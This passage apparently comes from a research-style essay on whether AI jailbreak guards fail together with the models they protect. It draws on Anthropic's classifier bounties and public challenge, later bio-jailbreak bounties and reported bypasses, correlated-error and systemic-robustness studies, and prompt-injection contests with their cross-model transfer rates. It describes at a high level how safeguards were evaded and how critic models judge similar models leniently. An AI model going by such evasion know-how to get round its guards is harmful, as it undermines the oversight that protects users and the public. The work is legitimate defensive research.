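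They also trained guards from three starting points, using the same data and settings. Pre-trained Haiku gave the best results. Haiku with the usual training to be helpful, honest and harmless did worse, as did Haiku with extra helpful-only training. The researchers think the concept of harm that the assistant models had already learned conflicted with the narrower definition in the constitution. Guard training evidently does not erase all the effects of earlier training. But the interference here came from the assistant training, which a developer can avoid by starting from the pre-trained model.

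The paper also gives more direct evidence that fine-tuning matters. On the automated tests, the guards trained from Haiku were more robust than Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a guard, even when the prompt included 32 worked examples. In the bomb-making study, by contrast, a strong model with a prompt beat smaller fine-tuned guards on one attack. The two studies' results may differ because of the training data, although Haiku was probably also a much stronger starting point than Llama 2 or Mistral 7B. When the researchers trained guards from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, the larger ones were consistently more robust.

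The paper omits the details and the comparison that a test of relatedness would need most. It does not say how much pre-training data Haiku and Sonnet share or whether Anthropic used distillation between them, and it includes no guard built on another developer's base model and trained on the same data. The researchers also withhold some details of the method for security. Even a guard with different weights would have been linked to the generator through its training examples, because Claude helped to write them, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the work.

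### The private bounty

Anthropic tested the prototype with a bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find faults. It invited 405 of 800 applicants through the company HackerOne, and about 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants knew the system's general design and could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of ten forbidden questions they got it to answer.

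A language model graded the answers against lists of key points drawn from a helpful-only model's replies. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as the average helpful-only reply. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the helpful-only model's, no report succeeded on more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

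One reported attack, which at first looked like a universal jailbreak, exploited a bug in the surrounding software. The bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the output guard had flagged the response. Better training of the guard would not have prevented this.

The researchers then reran a random 10% of the bounty's prompts on different versions of the system. The helpful-only model gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and the ordinary safety-trained model to about 14%. Adding the input guard lowered that rate to 2%, and using both guards lowered it to 0.5%. So the two guards together missed about one in 28 of the attacks that worked on the safety-trained model.

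That is a low rate for guards fine-tuned from the model they protected, but two features of the test make it weaker evidence that their failures are independent. First, the prototype was so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, and a guard that blocks so much will catch many attacks whatever it has learned. Second, participants had changed their questions so much to get past the guards that even the helpful-only model usually gave nothing harmful. The paper does not report the guards' miss rate on attacks that the generator refused, so we can't calculate the correlation ρ between their failures. An improved version had an even lower attack success rate and a false refusal rate of about 1.74%, but the bounty participants had not designed attacks against it.

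### The automated test and its costs

For the automated test, the researchers trained new guards on a constitution about chemical weapons. They generated thousands of jailbreak attempts, including 5,681 that used techniques missing from the guards' training data, and kept only prompts that worked on a helpful-only model. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the guards, so about one in 20 of Claude's failures remained. The selection of prompts is one reason the rate against Claude alone was so high. No single technique produced answers to all ten questions.

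The guards' performance on unfamiliar techniques suggests that they had learned more than a list of old attacks. But the same team wrote the constitution, designed the attacks and set the guards' thresholds. It chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks in its own dataset within fixed limits on false refusals. An outside attacker might try different kinds of attacks.

These guards had much smaller drawbacks than the prototype. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They raised computing costs by 23.7%. People who ask about chemistry were affected more. In a set of 1,000 chemistry conversations, the generator refused 3.6% and the guards blocked another 3.4%. The guards also wrongly flagged 26% of difficult chemistry questions from GPQA, an academic test. At the same level of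 robustness, larger guards generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the mistakes probably come partly from the guards' limited knowledge of chemistry.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions and spent about 3,700 hours on the task. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days.

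Anthropic judged that one of the four attackers had found a universal jailbreak. It considered a second attacker's jailbreak borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the method for other questions. The other two got answers to every question, but their methods were not general enough to qualify. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The grader, Claude, also made mistakes. It compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that regrading would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. It regraded submissions from the two participants who had passed seven levels but not the eighth.

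The challenge showed that these guards could be broken, but it did not refute the view that training matters. Anthropic does not report how the successful inputs would have done against an unguarded Claude, or against the same guards built on another company's model. The jailbreak could have exploited a weakness inherited from the base model, a gap in the training data, or something any language model would have missed.

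### What a bounty can and cannot establish

A bounty gives better evidence than a fixed list of attacks because participants can notice what a guard blocks and try something else, and the chance of a prize gives them a reason to continue. But it only measures how hard a particular group found a particular task.

If the 183 active participants in the private bounty had been a random sample of attackers, the success rate per person could still be as high as about 1.6% at the 95% confidence level, even though none of them succeeded. The later public result, one universal jailbreak among 339 participants, is within this limit. Real attackers also share methods, so many people may be able to use a jailbreak that one person finds. A determined group with months to work could do better than either set of participants.

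The choice of questions strongly affects the result. In the private bounty, only four reports contained an adequate answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. If the set had included only the easier questions, someone might well have found a universal jailbreak under the same rules.

The result also depends on counting only attacks that answer every question. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, objected that a jailbreak working on only some questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend their choice with a simple model of a multi-step process. They assume that an attacker has a 95% chance of completing a step with full detail and a 50% chance with partial detail. Their best participant's results suggest full detail for 60% of steps and partial detail for the rest, which gives an average chance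 of 77% per step. Over 50 steps, they estimate that the guards cut the chance of finishing by about five orders of magnitude. They also assume that steps succeed or fail independently and that the attacker can't recover from a bad answer by asking again. They admit that real users probably could, so Willison's objection still matters, especially for tasks with few difficult steps.

Rewards also affect the results. In the private bounty, an answer with half the normal detail earned payment, so participants had little reason to look for a better one. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* reported a complaint that the public challenge asked the community to work without reward. Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day of the challenge. All the successes came after that, but participants had also had more time to experiment by then, so we can't tell how much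 the money contributed.

The public challenge was in some ways easier for attackers than a real attack would be. They quickly learned from a grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to carry out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the guards unchanged throughout the challenge. In normal operation, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger a guard, and it plans to protect its more capable models with measures that include stronger classifiers that look for jailbreaks after they happen.

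### Bounties up to late 2026

Developers have since raised the rewards and turned some of these contests into permanent programmes. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (July 2025) invited researchers to attempt a ten-level challenge on biological and chemical risks in ChatGPT agent. The table gives the terms of later programmes from Anthropic (2025), OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and an announcement by OpenAI (2026).

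| Developer and date | System | Target | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with updated classifiers | Universal jailbreak on CBRN topics | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | One prompt that answers ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, ongoing in March 2026 | Its most advanced deployed model and classifiers | Universal jailbreak on biological questions | $35,000 |
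| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | One prompt that answers five biological questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and, until 27 July, GPT-5.5 | Universal jailbreak of a biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

The public learns less from these programmes than it did from the two early Anthropic tests. Anthropic's ongoing programme and OpenAI's 2026 programmes require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Outsiders can't treat the absence of a published break as evidence that nobody has found one. The targets have also changed. OpenAI's GPT-5 terms offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts, which partly meets Willison's objection. The GPT-5.5 contest had only five questions, which makes the two contests hard to compare. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the GPT-5.5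 contest also covered only the model's use in OpenAI's Codex desktop application.

The launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 shows that a bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak can still leave a system's security in dispute. *Claude Fable 5'in güvenlik korumalarının kırıldığı iddia edildi*, a Turkish news report, relays the company's statement that external testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. It also reports a researcher's claim to have bypassed the safeguards within 48 hours of the launch. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic disputed the researcher's claim, arguing that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only public information. Anthropic also made the central claim of this view, that overcoming the model's own refusals does not disable the separate safeguards.

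A bypass reported by researchers at Amazon led the US government to impose export controls, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic called it a borderline case that gave access only to routine defensive security work, which the guards normally block as a precaution. It trained a new classifier for the behaviour and reports that this stops the technique in over 99% of cases. The bounty result and the bypass can both be genuine, because the bounty covered only universal techniques, and a technique can matter without being universal. ThreatCluster, a security news service, reports that Anthropic has since proposed a five-level scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks and opened a HackerOne bounty for them.

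After complaints about blocked biology work, Anthropic also retrained Fable 5's guard to allow more harmless uses, by rewriting the constitution and generating new training data. Anthropic can thus widen or narrow the "safety margin" of harmless requests that a guard blocks to be safe. The retraining is good evidence that new data can change a guard's decisions on behaviours its developers have identified. The 99% figure gives little indication of how the guard would do against an unreported attack, because it concerns a technique Anthropic already knew about when it trained the classifier. Anthropic's newer design, Constitutional Classifiers++, adds probes on the generator's activations.

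## The view that all model families are converging on the same weaknesses

An operator can pair a Llama generator with a Qwen guard to avoid using the same base model for both, but people who hold the convergence view think the two are less independent than they seem. Rival developers train on much of the same web text, use nearly the same network designs and follow similar recipes for safety training. Their models may even have been distilled from the same model.

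Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. They describe the many available models as resting on a "deceptively narrow technical stack" and call the result they fear a vulnerability monoculture. Reid and colleagues used a similar term for agents that all run one base model, but this kind of monoculture could arise among models that look unrelated. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, and members of the open-model community have fine-tuned models from five developers on text attributed to Claude.

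There is a good deal of evidence that model families are becoming alike in general, but much less that they are coming to share weaknesses an attacker can use.

### Convergence in how models represent their inputs

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the broadest version of the claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that as neural networks improve, their representations approach a common statistical model of reality, regardless of their training data and objectives.

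We can't compare two networks' activations number by number, because each network has its own layout. Huh and colleagues instead compare which items each network treats as similar. For each item i in a test set, they find the k items with the closest representations in network A, and the k closest in network B. The alignment between the networks is the average overlap:

alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

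where n is the number of items and A(i) and B(i) are the two sets of neighbours. If k is 10 and the networks typically have three neighbours in common, the alignment is 0.3. Researchers have since used a similarity measure to study jailbreak transfer, which a later section covers.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models were more similar to the vision models, although the language models had been trained only on text and the vision models mainly on images. The researchers offer three possible reasons: a network that must do many tasks has fewer workable solutions, a larger network is more likely to find the best of them, and training favours simple solutions.

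If this hypothesis is right, a guard and a generator built on capable models would encode a message in similar ways even if their developers had shared nothing. But the alignment between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that score reflects strong alignment plus noise or large remaining differences. They also say that systems built for one narrow purpose might not converge, because shortcuts may work better for them. A guard has a narrow purpose but a general base model, so the hypothesis applies more clearly to the base model than to the finished guard.

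*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Many similarity scores rise when networks have more activations per layer, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours networks with more layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that any real correspondence disappeared, measured the similarity that remained, and counted only similarity above that level.

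Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used score that compares the overall arrangement of the items, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The corrected score also no longer rose systematically with model size. The nearest-neighbour measure kept a correlation of about 0.85. The researchers conclude that capable models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are.

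Their analysis also helps interpret the alignment of 0.16. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours each, two unrelated layers would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance (10 divided by 1,023). Searching for the best pair of layers raises this somewhat. An alignment of 0.16 is therefore more than chance, but most of the neighbours still differ.

Comparisons between language models are more relevant to guards than comparisons with vision models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) covers language models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports that untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, while trained ones had 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from the shared architecture, and training reduces it. CKA is one of the similarity scores that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so the exact values are hard to interpret. The paper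 proposes that language models converge in how they represent an input but diverge in what they do with it.

That distinction matters for jailbreaks because some disguise the harm in a request and others, as Zhao and colleagues found, only suppress the refusal. If models are similar mainly in how they represent inputs, disguises might transfer between families more easily than attacks on refusal. None of these studies tested this. A shared representation is also not a weakness in itself, since two models that both represent harm accurately could both detect it.

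### The same wrong answers

Other researchers test whether models make the same mistakes, without looking inside them. Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so a fair measure of similarity has to discount agreement on correct answers.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used public results for 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and for 71 models on HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard. On Hugging Face, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On HELM, the figures were 60% and 33.3%.

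Some of this agreement came from models being related. Kim and colleagues used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. On Hugging Face, having the same developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6 points. Based on the regression figures, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree about 5 points more often. On HELM, having the same developer raised agreement by 2.2 points, while the same increase in accuracy raised it by about 13.5 points. HELM lacks consistent information about architectures, so its developer figure captures only part of the effect of models being related. Still, both datasets fit the convergence view's central prediction that better models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies.

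Developers' names can be a poor guide to how similar two models are. Kim and colleagues also found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a more detailed measure, called CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

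κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the results, and then averages over questions. The expected agreement is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)·w

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and w is the chance that two models choosing at random among the wrong options pick the same one. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum.

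Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and always fully confident. Then w is 1/3, and c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If the models actually give the same answer on 76% of questions, κ is (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.31.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, sorted into five bands by accuracy. Within each band, they compared each model only with models from other developers, to rule out distillation within a company or continued training of one model as the cause of any similarity. More accurate models had more similar errors on two sets of difficult questions, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which suggests that common training recipes may contribute. Early tests of a different architecture, Mamba, suggested that changing the architecture alone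 would probably not make errors less similar.

The similarity also affected how models judged other models. Nine models judged the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers, and all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84. This is partly because better models deserve higher scores, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, even though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A critic from another developer could therefore still be too lenient towards a generator that makes the same mistakes.

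The measure Kim and colleagues used on exam questions would be uninformative for guards. A guard usually gives one of two verdicts, so two guards that are both wrong about a message always agree. For guards, we need to measure how often they are wrong about the same messages, and CAPA can be adapted to do this. When there are only two possible answers and the models report no probabilities, CAPA reduces to an older measure, error consistency. If the two components have equal failure rates, error consistency equals the correlation ρ in the formula for joint failure.

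Exam questions also contain wrong answers that anyone might find tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Majority voting is a poor way to combine guards because those that make the same mistake can outvote one that is right. If an operator instead blocks a message whenever any guard flags it, one correct guard is enough to stop an attack, but the false refusals from all the guards add up.

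When every model gets a question wrong, they do not always choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. The share of models choosing the most common wrong answer on each question was spread almost evenly from about 23%, the level expected by chance, to 100%. A jailbreak differs from these questions because someone has searched for an input that causes the error.

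### How many attacks does it take to break a whole pool?

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose a measure for deliberate attacks, which they call systemic adversarial robustness (SAR). It is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together break a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool. If M is the size of the pool and δ is the share of models the attacker is willing to leave unbroken,

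SAR = k*/M

where k* is the smallest number of allowed inputs that break at least (1 − δ)M models between them. Each model has to fall to only one of the inputs.

For example, suppose a pool has six models, A to F. One input breaks A, B, C and D, another breaks D, E and F, and no single input breaks all six. k* is therefore 2, and the SAR for the whole pool is 2/6, or about 0.33. If the attacker wants to break only half of the models, the input that breaks four of them is enough, and the SAR is 1/6. A pool in which every model needs its own attack would score 6/6. A low score means a few inputs can break many of the models.

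The measure shows whether attacks break the same models, which success rates leave out. If two attacks each break three of the six models, their average success rate is 50% whether or not they break the same three, but together they break all six only if they have no models in common.

Calculating k* exactly would mean checking every possible combination of inputs, so the researchers estimate it. They use an automated attack to search for an input that breaks as many models as possible, remove those models from the pool, and repeat the search on the rest until they have broken enough. This can use more inputs than necessary, because the best first choice may leave models that take more inputs to break. The researchers prove a limit on that excess, but the limit depends on how close each search comes to the best available input, which nobody can observe.

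They tested pools of six and eight open models on 100 harmful requests. They measured the original models, fine-tuned them on outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and measured again, then fine-tuned them on outputs of Claude Opus and measured a third time. The table gives the average number of inputs needed, with the paper's ratios converted to counts where necessary.

| Pool and target | Original models | After R1 outputs | After R1 and then Claude outputs |
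|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, break all | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Six models, break half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models, break all | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Eight models, break half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

Every row shows a drop, but the pattern varies. Training on R1 outputs made little difference to the six models and a large difference to the eight, while training on Claude outputs did the reverse. The researchers don't think either teacher is consistently more harmful. The paper names the Claude teacher as Opus 4.6 in some places and Opus 4.5 in others.

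The eight-model pool, drawn from five developers, is more relevant to guards because it includes gpt-oss-20b, a Granite model and three Qwen3 models, all from families that also supply open guards. However, the pool contains no guards, so it shows only what may happen to the base models of guards.

It is harder to say how much of the fall comes from shared weaknesses, because the count also drops if each model becomes easier to break individually. The researchers treat a model that complies with the plain, unmodified request as already broken, and they give a request the maximum score of 1 when the search never reaches its target. If fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs weakened some models' refusals, the count would fall even without any new overlap between them. The original members of the six-model pool were pre-trained models without safety training, so some of their apparent robustness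 may have been an inability to answer usefully.

In a pool of ten small language models, distillation from R1 reduced the SAR for 85% of the pool by 15.0% and the models' average individual robustness by 5.3%. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the number of attacks needn't change in proportion to individual robustness. But SAR dropped earlier in training than individual robustness did, which suggests that the models' weaknesses also came to overlap more.

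Cleaner evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained 20 classifiers with varied architectures and training data, then trained them further on 240,000 digits labelled by a single teacher model. Breaking 85% of the classifiers then took substantially fewer attacks, with no noticeable change in how easy each one was to break individually. In this simple setting, sharing a teacher seems to have made the models' weaknesses more alike. A comparison with classifiers that each learned from a different teacher would help separate the effect of sharing a teacher from the effect of extra training.

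All these numbers also depend on the attack. A stronger search might find one input that breaks a pool for which a weaker search needed four, so the estimate can only overstate the number of inputs required. The paper reports that the numbers also fell with several other automated attacks. For one of them, though, it used 25 requests for the original models and a separately chosen 22 for the models trained on Claude outputs, which makes the before-and-after comparison much weaker.

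### Transfer between developers in public competitions

Gray Swan AI, a company that runs contests to find faults in AI systems, has tested attack transfer on leading commercial models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest it ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules while acting as agents in 44 simulated jobs, and over 62,000 of the attempts succeeded.

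The researchers then took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. Transfer was high overall, and models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had similar patterns of weakness. Attacks also transferred between models from different developers. One attack, with only the requested task changed, caused violations in 45% to 58% of the scenarios on three of Google's Gemini models, and in 33% on both Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R. The paper takes the high transfer as a sign of "underlying shared vulnerabilities".

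*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives more precise rates from a later contest. This one was limited to indirect prompt injections, and an attack usually had to leave no sign in the agent's final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

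The researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on all 13 models and two more. Transfer turned out to be very uneven:

| Model on which the attack first worked | Result on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | Above 10% on every other model except Opus 4.5, where 1% to 5% worked |
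| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

The rates for Opus 4.5 are even higher than they look, because an attack doesn't always work a second time on the model it was made for. For the Claude and GPT models, the repeat rate was 50% or somewhat more. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on some rival models about as reliably as attacks on robust models work when repeated on their original target. But there were only 44 such attacks, and an attack that beats the strongest model in a contest is by definition unusual.

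Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on robust models exploit something basic in how language models follow instructions, while attacks on weaker models rely on simpler tricks. But attacks on robust models could also work on weaker ones without the models sharing any specific weakness. If models differ mainly in how robust they are overall, an attack that beats the most robust model will usually beat the rest.

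Either way, the direction of transfer matters for choosing a guard. If the same pattern held for guards, a weak guard from another developer would add little protection against an attack that had already beaten a strong generator. A strong guard could stop nearly every attack made for a weak generator, as the 0% transfer rate from Qwen3 VL to Opus 4.5 suggests. But the models in these contests were acting as agents, not giving safety verdicts, so the rates may differ for guards.

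Some of the transfer probably occurred because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, as the researchers warn. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, but a single participant had submitted all of them. This shows that the attack was versatile, but not that the nine models would share a weakness if different people had attacked each one separately.

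These models are also several generations old now. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held further rounds of the injection contest in 2026, as late as August, so newer models have faced the same kind of test.

### How much independence remains

Critics of the convergence view can accept most of this evidence and still think changing developers is worthwhile. When two models on Hugging Face were both wrong, they chose different wrong answers more than half the time. Models still agreed more often when they shared a developer or architecture, so the families had not become interchangeable. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 successful attacks on Qwen that did not work on any of the closed commercial models. They also found that robustness depended more on a model's family and training recipe than on its general ability.

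The SAR results also suggest that models still differ in useful ways. After both rounds of distillation, breaking all eight models still took 3.824 inputs on average. This is somewhat reassuring when many organisations run different models, because an attacker would need several methods to reach them all.

A pipeline is harder to attack than a pool. SAR lets the attacker use a different input for each model, but in a pipeline the same message has to defeat both the generator and its input guard. Two models broken by different inputs both count as broken in the pool, even though a pipeline built from them could still stop both attacks. However, it took only 1.40 inputs on average to break half of the eight distilled models, and no developer had supplied more than three of them. Some of those models may have complied with the plain request, but the low average still makes it likely that single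 inputs often worked across developers.

The distillation results also give operators a reason to ask how a model was trained, as well as who released it. A Qwen guard and a Llama generator both trained on R1's outputs may be less independent than two models from one company that had different teachers. But developers don't always disclose their models' teachers, and community versions of open models often come with only an unverified claim about the source of their training text.

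## The view that safeguards should be built on different models

The advice to mix safeguards from different models draws on ideas older than language models. It comes partly from computer security, where people worried about nearly everyone running the same software, and partly from safety engineering, where people tried to build reliable systems out of several imperfect programs. In the safety engineers' experiments, variety helped, but much less than they had expected.

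### Software monoculture

Geer, Pfleeger and five other security specialists (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance was dangerous because most of the world's computers ran Windows and so had the same vulnerabilities. They called this a monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda had spread quickly because their makers could usually guess what software the next target ran.

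Geer and colleagues distinguished replication from diversification. A spare copy of a system protects against random faults but not against an attack that can reach every copy. To defend against such attacks, they recommended running more than one kind of operating system. By the same reasoning, an operator who runs the generator's own weights as a guard has added something close to a copy, although the guard has a different prompt and task.

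The report relied on analogy and recent worms, and did not measure how much less damage a mixed population of computers would suffer. Its publisher, an industry association, had already warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. Geer lost his job at the consulting company @Stake after co-writing the report. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Microsoft later announced that it would scramble code in Windows Vista to make it more resistant to viruses and worms, so some variety may be possible without changing supplier.

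Geer and colleagues were mainly concerned with attacks that spread, so their warning is most relevant to populations of agents that read each other's messages. A system in which several programs do the same job is a closer precedent for a generator and its guard.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority answer. If three programs each failed on one input in 1,000, and their failures were independent, the majority would be wrong on about three inputs in a million.

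*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of that assumption. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data, produced 241 true-or-false results, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers used a different set for each one so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted any difference from a thoroughly tested reference program as a failure.

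Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, calculates that independent failures would have led to shared failures on about 127 inputs. Knight and Leveson's own test put the observed count about 100 standard deviations above the number expected under independence.

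The common faults that the researchers had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so where the students studied did not explain the overlap. In one case, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. These comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but they can give different answers when a computer rounds numbers. In another, more than one programmer remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

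About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The researchers suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others for almost everyone, and that testing may remove a programmer's individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. Something similar could happen to guards if their developers fix the unusual mistakes first, leaving those that most guards make.

Some advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. In the original paper, they had said only that calculations assuming independence would overestimate the benefit of redundancy, not that redundancy was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Knight and Leveson also examined every possible trio of programs.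 On average, a majority vote of three was about ten times more reliable than a single program, but some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### How varying difficulty correlates failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail on the same inputs even if their developers have had no contact and share no particular bad habit. This can happen just because some inputs are harder than others.

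Let θ(x) be the probability that a component fails on input x, if we pick the component at random from all those that developers might have produced. Now pick two components independently. For any one input, the failure of the first tells us nothing about the second, so

P(both fail on x) = θ(x)²

To get the overall rate, we average this over the inputs that arrive in use. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, which gives

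P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average over inputs, and Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies between them. The first term is the rate we would expect if failures were independent. The second can't be negative and is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

For example, suppose that each component fails with probability 0.2 on half the inputs and never fails on the other half. Each component fails on 10% of inputs overall, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 1%. But both fail on 4% of the hard half (0.2 × 0.2) and never on the easy half, which averages to 2%, twice the rate expected under independence. In the earlier formula for joint failure, this corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.11, even though the components have nothing in common except the task.

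If the first component fails, the input must have come from the hard half, so the second component's chance of failing rises from 10% to 20%.

The problem remains even when failure rates are low. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a hypothetical but plausible example in which inputs varied in difficulty and the average program failed on two in 10,000. A majority vote needed 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if the programs failed independently.

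There is some evidence that difficulty matters for safeguards too. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that it explained much of the association in most of the pairs they tested. But attackers don't send inputs at random, as they do in the model. In the example above, an attacker who could recognise the hard half would send only those inputs and defeat both components 4% of the time. An adaptive attacker could do even better by searching the hard half for inputs that almost always work.

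### Making different things difficult

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both components come from the same pool of possible designs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if the developers deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the joint failure rate becomes

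P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance of the two difficulties. It is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

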